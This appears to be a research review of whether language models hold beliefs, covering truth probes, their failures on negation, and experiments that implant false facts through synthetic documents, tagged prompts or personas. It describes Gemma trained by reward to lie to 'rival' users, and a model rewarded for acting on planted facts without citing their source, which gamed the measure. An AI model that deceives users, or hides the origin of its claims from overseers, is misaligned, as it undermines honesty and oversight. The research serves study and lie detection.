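Their tasks also make the interpreter's job unusually easy. Every case involves one yes-or-no fact, such as whether the patient has the disease, so a single number can represent a degree of belief. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the instructions specify when to act or what the payoffs are, so the interpreter doesn't have to infer the goal along with the belief. The experiments involved single decisions, so they don't show whether the method would work over a long task in which a model learns new facts and changes its plans.

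They also don't show whether one internal state produced all 16 outputs. If one doctor estimated each patient's risk of kidney disease and another, who had never met her, decided whom to screen, a single number for each patient would predict both doctors' outputs fairly well, even though no single mental state produced them, because both doctors can see which patients are old or have high blood pressure. Similarly, every prompt about a patient included the full profile, so a model could have made a fresh estimate each time, perhaps by a different process for bets than for probabilities.

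The experiments with shared reasoning partly answer this. The patient's profile stays the same within a case, so it can't explain why outputs that follow the same reasoning are more alike. But those outputs also share the text of the reasoning, and the model could be taking its estimate from that text. The main prompts also included an instruction to reason in writing before answering. If a model wrote that the risk was about 15% and then compared that figure with the threshold, some of the coordination between its answers and decisions would come from what it had written.

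An interpretationist can accept any of these explanations, but a representationalist needs to know more. Researchers could look for a state in the activations that varies with z, alter it, and check whether the stated probability, the bet and the screening decision change together.

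## Evidence from probes that separate true from false statements

Probes are the usual tool for finding such a state. When a probe separates true sentences from false ones, the activations must carry information about truth. Researchers disagree about what else this shows, because many other properties correlate with truth in the sentences people know how to label.

### How researchers build a truth probe

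The standard method has four steps:

1. Collect statements with known labels, about half of them true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer for one token, usually the last.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the labels from the activations.
4. Test the classifier on subjects missing from its training data.

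Researchers prefer to probe the last token because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. In "The Earth is round", the activations for "Earth" can't reflect whether the whole sentence is true.

The simplest classifier takes the average activations of the true statements, μ₁, and of the false ones, μ₀, and subtracts one from the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The result, w, is the truth direction. The score of a new statement with activations h is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the two averages:

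score = w · [h − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2]

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If μ₁ is (4, 2) and μ₀ is (2, 1), then w is (2, 1) and the midpoint is (3, 1.5). A statement with activations (3.5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, −0.5), so its score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Other probes use logistic regression or a small neural network.

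In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose which layer to probe by dividing the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio peaked at layer 12. In the older Llama-2-7B, it had a clear peak only for statements about Spanish translations, which suggests that this model didn't separate truth from falsehood in the same way across subjects.

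A flexible enough probe might create a distinction that the model doesn't make. Bao and colleagues checked for this by replacing the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. They measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Four kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights, so the distinction came from the model's training.

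Two studies from 2023 established the supervised method, which trains probes on statements labeled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on a language model's activations for 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, leaving out one subject at a time for testing. Marks and Tegmark used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as a direction. Bao and colleagues report that changing activations along this direction strongly affected the model's outputs.

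### Why early probes failed on negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b. The probes correctly classified between 69% and 97% of statements on subjects left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun". About half of these sentences were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

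| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the same facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data. The probes still did little better than guessing.

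A probe gives opposite labels to a sentence and its negation only if it gets both right or both wrong. With accuracies of 82% and 37%, it can get both right in at most 37% of pairs and both wrong in at most 18%, or 55% in total. This assumes the probe did about as well on the affirmative versions of the negated sentences as on the whole set. So it must have been incoherent in at least 45% of pairs, labeling both sentences true or both false.

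Scores below 50% are also informative, since reversing every verdict would turn 37% accuracy into 63%. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for such scores. According to the summary in Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a direction learned only from affirmative sentences mixes a general truth direction with a second direction that depends on polarity (whether the sentence is affirmative or negated).

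A toy model can show how this would make a probe label true sentences false and false ones true. In the model, the general direction g has length 1, and the polarity-sensitive direction s is perpendicular to g and has length 1.5. A true affirmative sentence adds g + s to the activations, and a true negated sentence adds g − s. The corresponding false sentences subtract the same vectors. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences finds the direction g + s, because g and s always change together in its data.

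| Sentence | Activations | Score along g + s | Score along g |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | g + s | 3.25 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | −g − s | −3.25 | −1 |
| True, negated | g − s | −1.25 | 1 |
| False, negated | −g + s | 1.25 | −1 |

The probe along g + s gets every affirmative sentence right and every negated one wrong. Bürger and colleagues proposed training on both kinds of sentence, which separates the two directions. In the toy model, with equal numbers of each, s cancels out of the averages and only g remains. Levinstein and Herrmann's extra training may have helped so little because it added only 550 negated sentences to more than 16,000 others, too few to cancel much out.

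If s were shorter than g, even a probe trained only on affirmative sentences would rank negated ones correctly. Bao and colleagues found something like this in more capable models when they trained probes on affirmative sentences about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the subjects for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier failure to the models' representations, not the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass while giving incoherent verdicts on many pairs of a sentence and its negation.

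### Training a probe without labels

Burns and colleagues turned negation into a training signal in their 2022 method, Contrast-Consistent Search. It needs pairs of sentences, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat", but no labels. For each pair, the probe outputs a number p(x⁺) for the affirmative sentence and p(x⁻) for its negation, both between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible on average:

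[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. Without the second term, a probe could get a loss of zero by outputting 0.5 for every sentence. With it, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.4 a loss of 0.16, and 0.99 and 0.01 a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values even if the model is unsure, and Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probe's outputs can't be the model's credences.

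The loss doesn't refer to truth. The table gives the outputs of three imaginary probes, each for an affirmative sentence and its negation, on the assumption that most people think bulls hate red.

| Affirmative sentence | Probe for truth | Probe for "contains no negation" | Probe for "most people believe it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth orbits the Sun. | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| Bananas are mammals. | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 |
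| Bulls hate the colour red. | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 |

All nine entries have the same loss. For 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is [0.99 − (1 − 0.01)]² + 0.01² = 0.0001, and swapping the numbers doesn't change it. Any feature that flips between a sentence and its negation can achieve an equally low loss.

Levinstein and Herrmann also say the method could mistake "true and commonly believed" for truth, but negating a sentence doesn't always reverse this feature. If a sentence is true but few people believe it, neither the sentence nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for this feature would output something like 0.01 for both, giving a loss of about 0.96. It could avoid this loss only by applying a different rule to negated sentences.

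The probe for "contains no negation" also appears in practice. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, the loss was very low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The worst possible score is 50%, because training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and researchers use whichever gives better results. At the fourth layer from the end, the probe's average output was 0.99 for affirmative sentences and 0.01 for negated ones.

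Burns and colleagues had anticipated this problem and tried to hide which sentences were negated. They normalized the negated and non-negated sentences separately, subtracting each group's average activations and dividing by the standard deviation. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but it didn't solve the problem. Matching the averages should stop a linear probe from separating the groups this easily, but the detailed results come from probes that are small neural networks, which can pick up other differences.

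Burns and colleagues reported accuracies above 80% on many datasets, slightly better than the models' own answers. But most of their models had a different design from today's chatbots. On GPT-J, the only one that shared that design, accuracy was 62%.

### What else a probe could track

Training on more negated sentences can fix the failure on negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general objection. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, so a probe that detects whether a statement is commonly believed or appears in textbooks would also do well on the test sentences. Researchers want to use probes on claims they can't check themselves, where what is commonly believed or in textbooks is most likely to differ from what is true.

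Mistakes in the labels make it harder to tell whether a probe detects truth or common belief. One of Azaria and Mitchell's statements is that humans have exactly the five familiar senses, which is at best doubtful. If it is labeled "true", a probe for common belief would match the label better than a probe for truth.

The probes could also be detecting whether a sentence is likely to be written, rather than whether it is true. Pretraining trains a model to predict text, and true sentences about capital cities are presumably much more common in that text than false ones. Bao and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between what people widely accept and what is true.

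Even a probe that perfectly separated true from false statements might not reveal what the model accepts. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing every tip, but the reversed tips aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on the original ones. A probe can likewise classify statements accurately from activations that the model uses in some other way, or not at all. Whether the model accepts those classifications depends on what happens after the layer the probe reads.

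A probe's score is also hard to interpret as a degree of belief. A score of 0.5 may mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't separate the activations. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest using chance events, where the correct credence is between 0 and 1. A prompt could describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and researchers could label "The ball drawn is purple" with 0.4.

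### Transfer to compound sentences and questions

A marker of truth should work for sentences joined by "and" or "or", and for answers to questions. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for compound statements made from the same facts. All the probes beat chance, but they did worse with "or" than with "and" on three of the six subjects, perhaps because the model had more trouble interpreting "or".

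Bao and colleagues then tested the probes on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, for which the model wrote its own short answers. The probes transferred to both, and on MMLU they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Giving the model five example questions with answers improved the results, and making three of the five answers wrong changed them very little. The probes' scores therefore seem to reflect the final answer rather than the general reliability of the text before it.

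A practical test used a probe to filter the model's answers to the trivia questions. Before filtering, 55% of the answers were correct. The probe classified 80% of the answers as true, and 64% of those were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones.

The probes also worked when the right answer depended on a passage in the prompt. This is good evidence that they work on a wide range of questions, but it makes them harder to interpret as detectors of belief. A probe could succeed on ordinary passages by tracking either truth or agreement with the passage. To find out which, researchers would need to test it on passages that contradict what the model learned in training. If a passage said the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, the answer "Rome" would match the passage but be false.

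### Statements that the model could not have learned about

Most probes must classify every sentence as true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third label, "neither", for statements that nothing in a model's training supports or contradicts. Since they couldn't inspect the models' training data, they used an existing program to invent plausible names and put these into sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They made similar sentences with invented drugs, diseases and English nouns, and mixed all of these with true and false ones.

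They compared probes on 16 models with between about 3 and 14 billion weights, using five criteria:

- Correlation: the probe classifies new statements correctly on the subject it was trained on.
- Generalisation: it also does so on other subjects.
- Selectivity: it doesn't label a statement true or false when the model could not know.
- Manipulation: changing activations along the probe's direction predictably changes the output.
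- Locality: the change mainly affects relevant words and not unrelated ones such as "elephant".

The usual two-way probes did badly on selectivity. Even when they could abstain if uncertain, they often confidently labelled statements about invented places as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's new probe was more selective and transferred better to other subjects. It combines three classifiers, for "true", "false" and "neither", and uses the activations of every token in the sentence, because information about truth might appear before the last token.

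A probe may detect the third label just by recognising strange words such as "Staakess", without finding any state that means "no verdict". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that using invented names to stand in for missing knowledge needs further checking. Real towns that a model can't locate would be a better test, because their names would look ordinary.

To test manipulation and locality together, they stopped the text just before the word that would settle its truth, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activations towards or away from the probe's "true" direction. They then compared the effect on the right continuation, "Latvia", with the effect on a random continuation of the same length. Suppose a shift towards "true" raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and a shift away lowers it by 0.4, while the random word's log-probability goes up and down by 0.1. The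 effect specific to the right answer is then:

[0.5 − (−0.4)] − [0.1 − (−0.1)] = 0.7

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided this effect by the variation that their statistical model left unexplained. With the strongest shift, the result was 0.44 for the new probe, 0.41 for the probe of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.16 for the difference between averages. So the models' outputs depend on these directions, at least when a model is completing a simple fact. The experiment doesn't test whether a model uses a finished statement in further reasoning or decisions, which matters more for belief.

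Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" aren't exact opposites, and conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood on a single axis. Part of this result may come from the way they trained the probe. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 1) for statements about invented things, so that true and false lie on one axis. If we find the "true" direction by subtracting the average of the other two groups from the average for true statements, and find the "false" direction in the same way, the third group shifts both directions off that axis. The cosine between them is then −0.8, instead of the −1 expected for exact opposites.

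### When the true answer is also the prescribed answer

Bürger and colleagues showed that a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can detect something that matches truth in those sentences instead of truth itself. Jayabahu found the same problem in training data where the model is always supposed to be honest. There, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so a probe that fits the labels could be detecting either one.

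Jayabahu demonstrates this with a game. The prompt states whether an access flag is set to 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change every time, so that a probe can't succeed just by predicting a particular letter. He trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing this way until it gave rivals a false answer every time.

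A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still separated true statements from false ones. The first result alone might have led someone to conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

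The backward result has a simple interpretation. With two possible values, the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the true one, so the same probe's two scores must add up to 1:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

The probe that scored 0.006 for truth therefore scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The model also always gave rivals that answer, so the probe may have detected what the model was about to output. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, so the comparison between the two probes isn't quite even, but it still shows that the activations contained the true value.

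A probe can classify every honest conversation correctly and still fail to track truth in other conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on conversations with allies under different versions of the instructions. When tested under one of these versions, both probes classified every new conversation with an ally correctly. When the same conversations were with rivals instead, one probe scored 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986.

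Because the prompt states the flag's value, a probe could succeed by finding a stored copy of that text. Jayabahu also tried a version where the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma, the probe could read the stated value by layer 4, but it couldn't read the inferred value until after layer 16, and could read it fully by layer 24, so the model seems to have computed it over successive layers. But in this version the models lied to rivals only some of the time, so he didn't reproduce the case of a model that always lies.

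Jayabahu found little evidence that the models used the direction that tracked truth best. Shifting the trained Gemma's activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a version of Gemma that had only been told to deceive rivals, shifts along the direction learned from allies moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93% when the flag was 1. Shifts along the direction learned from both groups, which tracked truth better, moved it only between 37% and 52%. In a third model, Qwen2.5-14B, a very large shift along the truth direction raised the share to 57%, but he cautions that such a shift might only push the model towards answering "1".

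### Labels from the model's own answers

Labels based on facts cause another problem for researchers looking for beliefs. If a model has a false belief, a perfect belief detector would disagree with the label, and the researchers would count the disagreement as an error. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise a version of this problem. We know from a map that Bissau isn't in Congo, but a model may have learned otherwise or may never have encountered the city.

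Researchers can avoid this by asking the model. In one test from *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked models each MMLU question ten times in a neutral setting and kept only the questions where all ten answers agreed. Like Ren and colleagues, they treated the neutral answer as the model's belief, whether or not it was correct. They then asked the question again with a hint from an answer key that pointed to a different option. For each question, they collected one answer that matched the neutral one and one that followed the hint. A detector has to tell these two answers apart, and it can't rely on subject matter because both answer the same question.

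The rule of ten is fairly strict. If the runs are independent, a question has about an 11% chance of passing when the model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, a 60% chance at 95%, and a 90% chance at 99%. The test therefore consists mostly of questions on which the model's answers are very stable, and provides little evidence about beliefs held with moderate confidence.

These labels also separate the neutral answer from the answer that the prompt encourages, which conversations with allies alone can't do. They still rely on the assumption that a model accepts what it says consistently. People normally have good reason to trust an answer key, so a model that switches its answer after the hint may have changed its mind, in which case it no longer believes the new answer is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues treat the hint as pressure, but a follow-up question on the same topic would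 help show whether the model uses the new answer in its later reasoning.

### Which standards each study tests

The table compares these studies against Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards.

| Study | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Yes | Negation only | Across subjects | No |
| Bao and colleagues | Yes | Negation, "and" and "or" | Across subjects, and from statements to questions | No |
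| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Yes | No | Across subjects | Yes, for completing simple facts |
| Jayabahu | Yes, for one value in a game | No | Across allies, rivals and prompts | Yes, with mostly weak effects |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, label design only | No, since it compares answers with the model's own | No | No | No |

The entries for coherence apply a loose standard. Levinstein and Herrmann, and Bao and colleagues, measured how well probes classified sets of negated or compound sentences. A direct test would compare a probe's outputs for related sentences, for example by checking that "A and B" never gets a higher value than "A". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad leave such tests to future work. Burns and colleagues do compare each sentence with its negation, but they train the probe to give the two consistent values, so this consistency isn't independent evidence that the model's own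 states are coherent.

Of the standards for interpreting a truth direction, showing that the model uses it would give the strongest evidence that it reflects what the model accepts. The two studies that tested use changed a single answer or the next few words, and neither checked whether the change affected the model's other conclusions. Researchers could test this by shifting a model's activations so that a probe classified "Riga is in Latvia" as false, then checking whether the model also changed its answer about which currency to take to Riga.

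## Experiments that implant false beliefs or assign a role

When a model correctly answers a question about a claim's consequences, researchers usually can't tell whether it inferred the answer from the claim or memorised it separately. They can reduce this problem by introducing a false claim. For example, they could train a model on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. If the model then predicts that bakeries will replace their ovens sooner, it probably inferred this from the new claim, since ordinary text about cakes would not support it.

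Researchers can also ask the model the same questions before and after they introduce the claim, to test whether the model treats it like the rest of its knowledge or like an instruction it is following temporarily. Assigning a role allows a similar test. Historians know many of the falsehoods that Charles Darwin accepted, so researchers can check whether a model playing him starts to treat them as true.

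### Training on documents from a false world

Synthetic document finetuning is further training on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this in four steps:

1. They described a world in which the claim is true, in several paragraphs that included supporting evidence and likely consequences.
2. A language model generated 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and revised them.
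3. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the trained model would be less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. They trained the model to predict all this text, as in pretraining.

They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims fell into four groups, from most to least plausible:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |
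| Events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (text that a developer puts before a conversation) and used the most convincing one for each claim. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, a program that changes a model's weights to connect a subject with a new object, for example, so that "the capital of France" leads to "Rome".

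### Three measures of belief depth

By belief depth, Slocum and colleagues mean how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They measure generalisation, robustness and internal representation.

An implanted claim generalises if the model uses it when nobody has mentioned it. In the cake example, the researchers asked for software to run a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted a world where the claim was true or the real world, and the researchers excluded answers it found ambiguous. Claims generalised well after prompting or document training, unless they were egregious, but poorly after direct editing. The effects sometimes extended to distantly related questions. For example, after training on the gravity claim, a model changed its estimates of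 how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

How well the models generalised depended on the variety of the documents. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, the models answered direct questions about the claim just as well but used it much less when answering indirect ones. So a model can learn to repeat a claim without learning to reason from it, and direct questions alone would not reveal the difference.

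Robustness is whether a model keeps the claim under scrutiny. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a text that endorsed the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some cited details from the invented world to argue that Claude was wrong. Even with up to 1,200 tokens of written reasoning, Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

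To test internal representation, they trained truth probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompting produced the same probe results as document training even though the prompted models dropped the claim under pressure. When a prompt asserts a claim, a probe that classifies the claim as true may therefore only be detecting that it fits the prompt.

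Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 claims that they did not implant. For each of these 60 subjects, they trained a probe to separate true from false on the other 59, then tested it on the one left out. After document training, the probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can distinguish the claims the probes missed from genuine knowledge, but the test shows only that probes trained on the other 59 subjects failed to.

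The claims that escaped detection were also the easiest to implant. The original model had no information that contradicted false claims about the latest events, and it often favoured the false version before any training because the real events were so surprising.

### Implanted claims that failed

Egregious claims scored worst on nearly every measure. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text stating the law, it correctly identified the law as false. No single credence explains both responses. The model could calculate with the law but did not accept it in every context, so its acceptance was too unstable to count as belief.

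Models typically began to agree with a false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and agreement with egregious claims kept rising beyond that. The variety of documents also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training the same but used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, agreement with one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%.

The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer to a multiple-choice question, compared with the true one, also partly predicted which claims would succeed. It accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a much weaker predictor.

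### Pretending that a claim is true

Slocum and colleagues tested whether document training just teaches a model to pretend. They told a model without this training to pretend that a false claim was true. It agreed with the claim on direct questions, much as a document-trained model did, but agreed far less often when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. When a false answer would cause someone real harm, the pretending model also abandoned the claim much more often than the trained one if the claim was a subtle falsehood or concerned events before the end of the training data.

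They then varied what the model saw during training. In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice made the training less effective for egregious claims but had little or no effect for the others, although the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked. In another version, they trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt told it that the claim was false and that it had to pretend otherwise. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer agreed with the claim.

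The second result is better evidence that pretending a claim is true and accepting it are different for a model. Both kinds of training rewarded the model for producing text that fitted the false claim, but only one changed its answers in ordinary conversations. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the other kind changed a part of the model that handles role-play. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to produce the claim only after an instruction to pretend. On either explanation, the model did not come to rely on the false claim by default.

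### Putting the false fact in the prompt

Document training requires a new model for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact in a special tag at the start of the prompt. They put a tag before each training document, containing the fact the document was about. After training, they put facts from outside the training data in the tag.

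Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without citing the tag or prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. They use "believes" only to mean that the model behaves as if it believes. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model acted on some facts but almost always attributed them to the prompt. For false facts from two public datasets, the rate was lower but also rose with more training facts, from about 0.16 after 100 to 0.6 after 4,000.

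The trained model was nearly as good at inferring consequences and making estimates as models trained on a single fact. In one example, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. Asked how old the company was, the model wrote that it remembered this founding date and calculated an age of 28 years, taking the current year to be 2023.

The implanted belief was weaker when someone challenged it. In a test with 80 facts, the trained model still asserted the false fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on one fact resisted rebuttals better. The method also worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on the facts about 90% of the time but acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Most of its apparent belief therefore came from following the tag.

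To reduce such citations, Sutradhar and Roger trained the smaller model further with rewards for acting on the fact and never mentioning where it came from. The belief rate rose, and the share of conversations in which the fact survived two rebuttals rose to 55%. They warn that this training optimised the model directly against their main measure, so the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. One failed run illustrates the danger, since the model almost stopped writing any reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0.

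### Reading words from the activations

Because of this problem, Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs in the activations that the model regarded the fact as false. They used the Jacobian lens, a method from Gurnee and colleagues that lists the words an activation points towards, whether or not the model later produces them.

If h is the list of activations at some middle layer, the lens computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

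scores = U · norm(J · h)

J is a table of numbers that estimates how a small change in each activation at that layer would affect the activations at the last layer. In the model's own final steps, the function norm rescales the last layer's activations, and the table U converts them into a score for each possible next token. The lens therefore converts a middle layer's activations into token scores, much as the model does with its last layer.

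Sutradhar and Roger took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted how many were among 50 English and Chinese words such as "wrong", "false" and "mistaken". They took these readings just after the model had read the fact in the tag and averaged them over layers 16 to 28:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average falsity count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
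| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to use the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to use the tag | True | 0.010 |

In the original model, a false fact produced about one falsity word in every two readings, but in the model trained to use the tag, false facts produced hardly more of these words than true ones did. The results were similar when Sutradhar and Roger fitted a separate lens to each trained model, so the low counts don't come from a lens that no longer suited the model.

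This is useful evidence because the rewards depended only on the model's text, so the further training did not directly reward removing falsity words from the model's activations. But a low count shows only that the model isn't flagging the fact as false, not that it accepts the fact. A model that had learned not to assess anything inside the tag would also have a low count.

There is some evidence for that alternative. When Sutradhar and Roger put ordinary false statements in the system prompt without a tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones, so training had reduced the response to falsehoods in the system prompt generally. Before the extra training with rewards, the count also didn't predict which facts the model would defend (correlation 0.03). After that training, the model defended facts with higher counts less often (correlation −0.37).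 The counts may have varied too little before the extra training to predict anything, but a measure of belief should ideally predict which beliefs the model will defend when challenged.

### Models playing historical figures

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether giving a model a role changes what it represents as true. They used 15 personas, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and generic characters such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they generated 120 era-believed statements, which are false but would probably have been accepted by the person, and 120 era-false statements on similar topics, which the person would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have agreed that light waves travel through an invisible medium called the aether.

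They compared several ways of inducing a persona:

- a system prompt that described the character;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name;
- further training on 300 answers written in character;
- Open Character Training, which trains a model to prefer answers in character and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

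The prompt and the 300 answers made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character at least 98% of the time, so if the model didn't adopt the character's beliefs, it wasn't because it failed to take on the role. The biographical questions made it identify as the character only about half the time, which makes their effect on belief harder to judge.

Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the probe scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, and measured how much each kind of training raised the score of the relevant falsehoods. They also recorded how often the model defended planted falsehoods when challenged, and how often it reasoned from them when answering another question. For the misaligned model, the last two columns cover 13 kinds of statement, but the probe result covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible.

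| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Defended | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers could talk like Darwin but seldom defended his mistaken beliefs. Its system prompt described Darwin as modest, which may be part of the reason it gave in. Modesty can't be the whole reason, because across the personas, models with this training defended their character's true beliefs 65% of the time. They also often withdrew a false claim while staying in character. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes a model's outputs but has little effect on what it represents as true.

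Open Character Training also made the model deny modern truths that its character would have rejected, 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Its probe results are harder to compare with those for emergent misalignment because the two figures in the table appear to come from different layers. The 0.12 for Open Character Training matches a result from layer 30, which measures how much more probe scores rose for era-believed statements than for era-false ones. The 0.28 for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56, where the same difference for Open Character Training was 0.20. The gap between the two methods may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

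Even shallow role-play affected the activations. A system prompt lowered the probe scores of all kinds of statement, but at layer 30 the drop before rescaling was smaller for era-believed statements (0.91) than for era-false ones (1.88). The truth probe might therefore have been detecting what the character would say, much as Jayabahu's probe followed the answer that the rules of a game prescribed. To check, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003.

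This makes it unlikely that the two probes detect the same property, but their scores could still be related. The height and weight axes of a graph are at right angles, yet taller people tend to weigh more. Statements that people once believed also tend to be more plausible than those they rejected, and a truth probe may respond to plausibility. The results for individual statements better support using the probe. The share of statements that models defended when challenged rose from about 7% for low scores to 27% for high ones, although the correlation was only 0.21.

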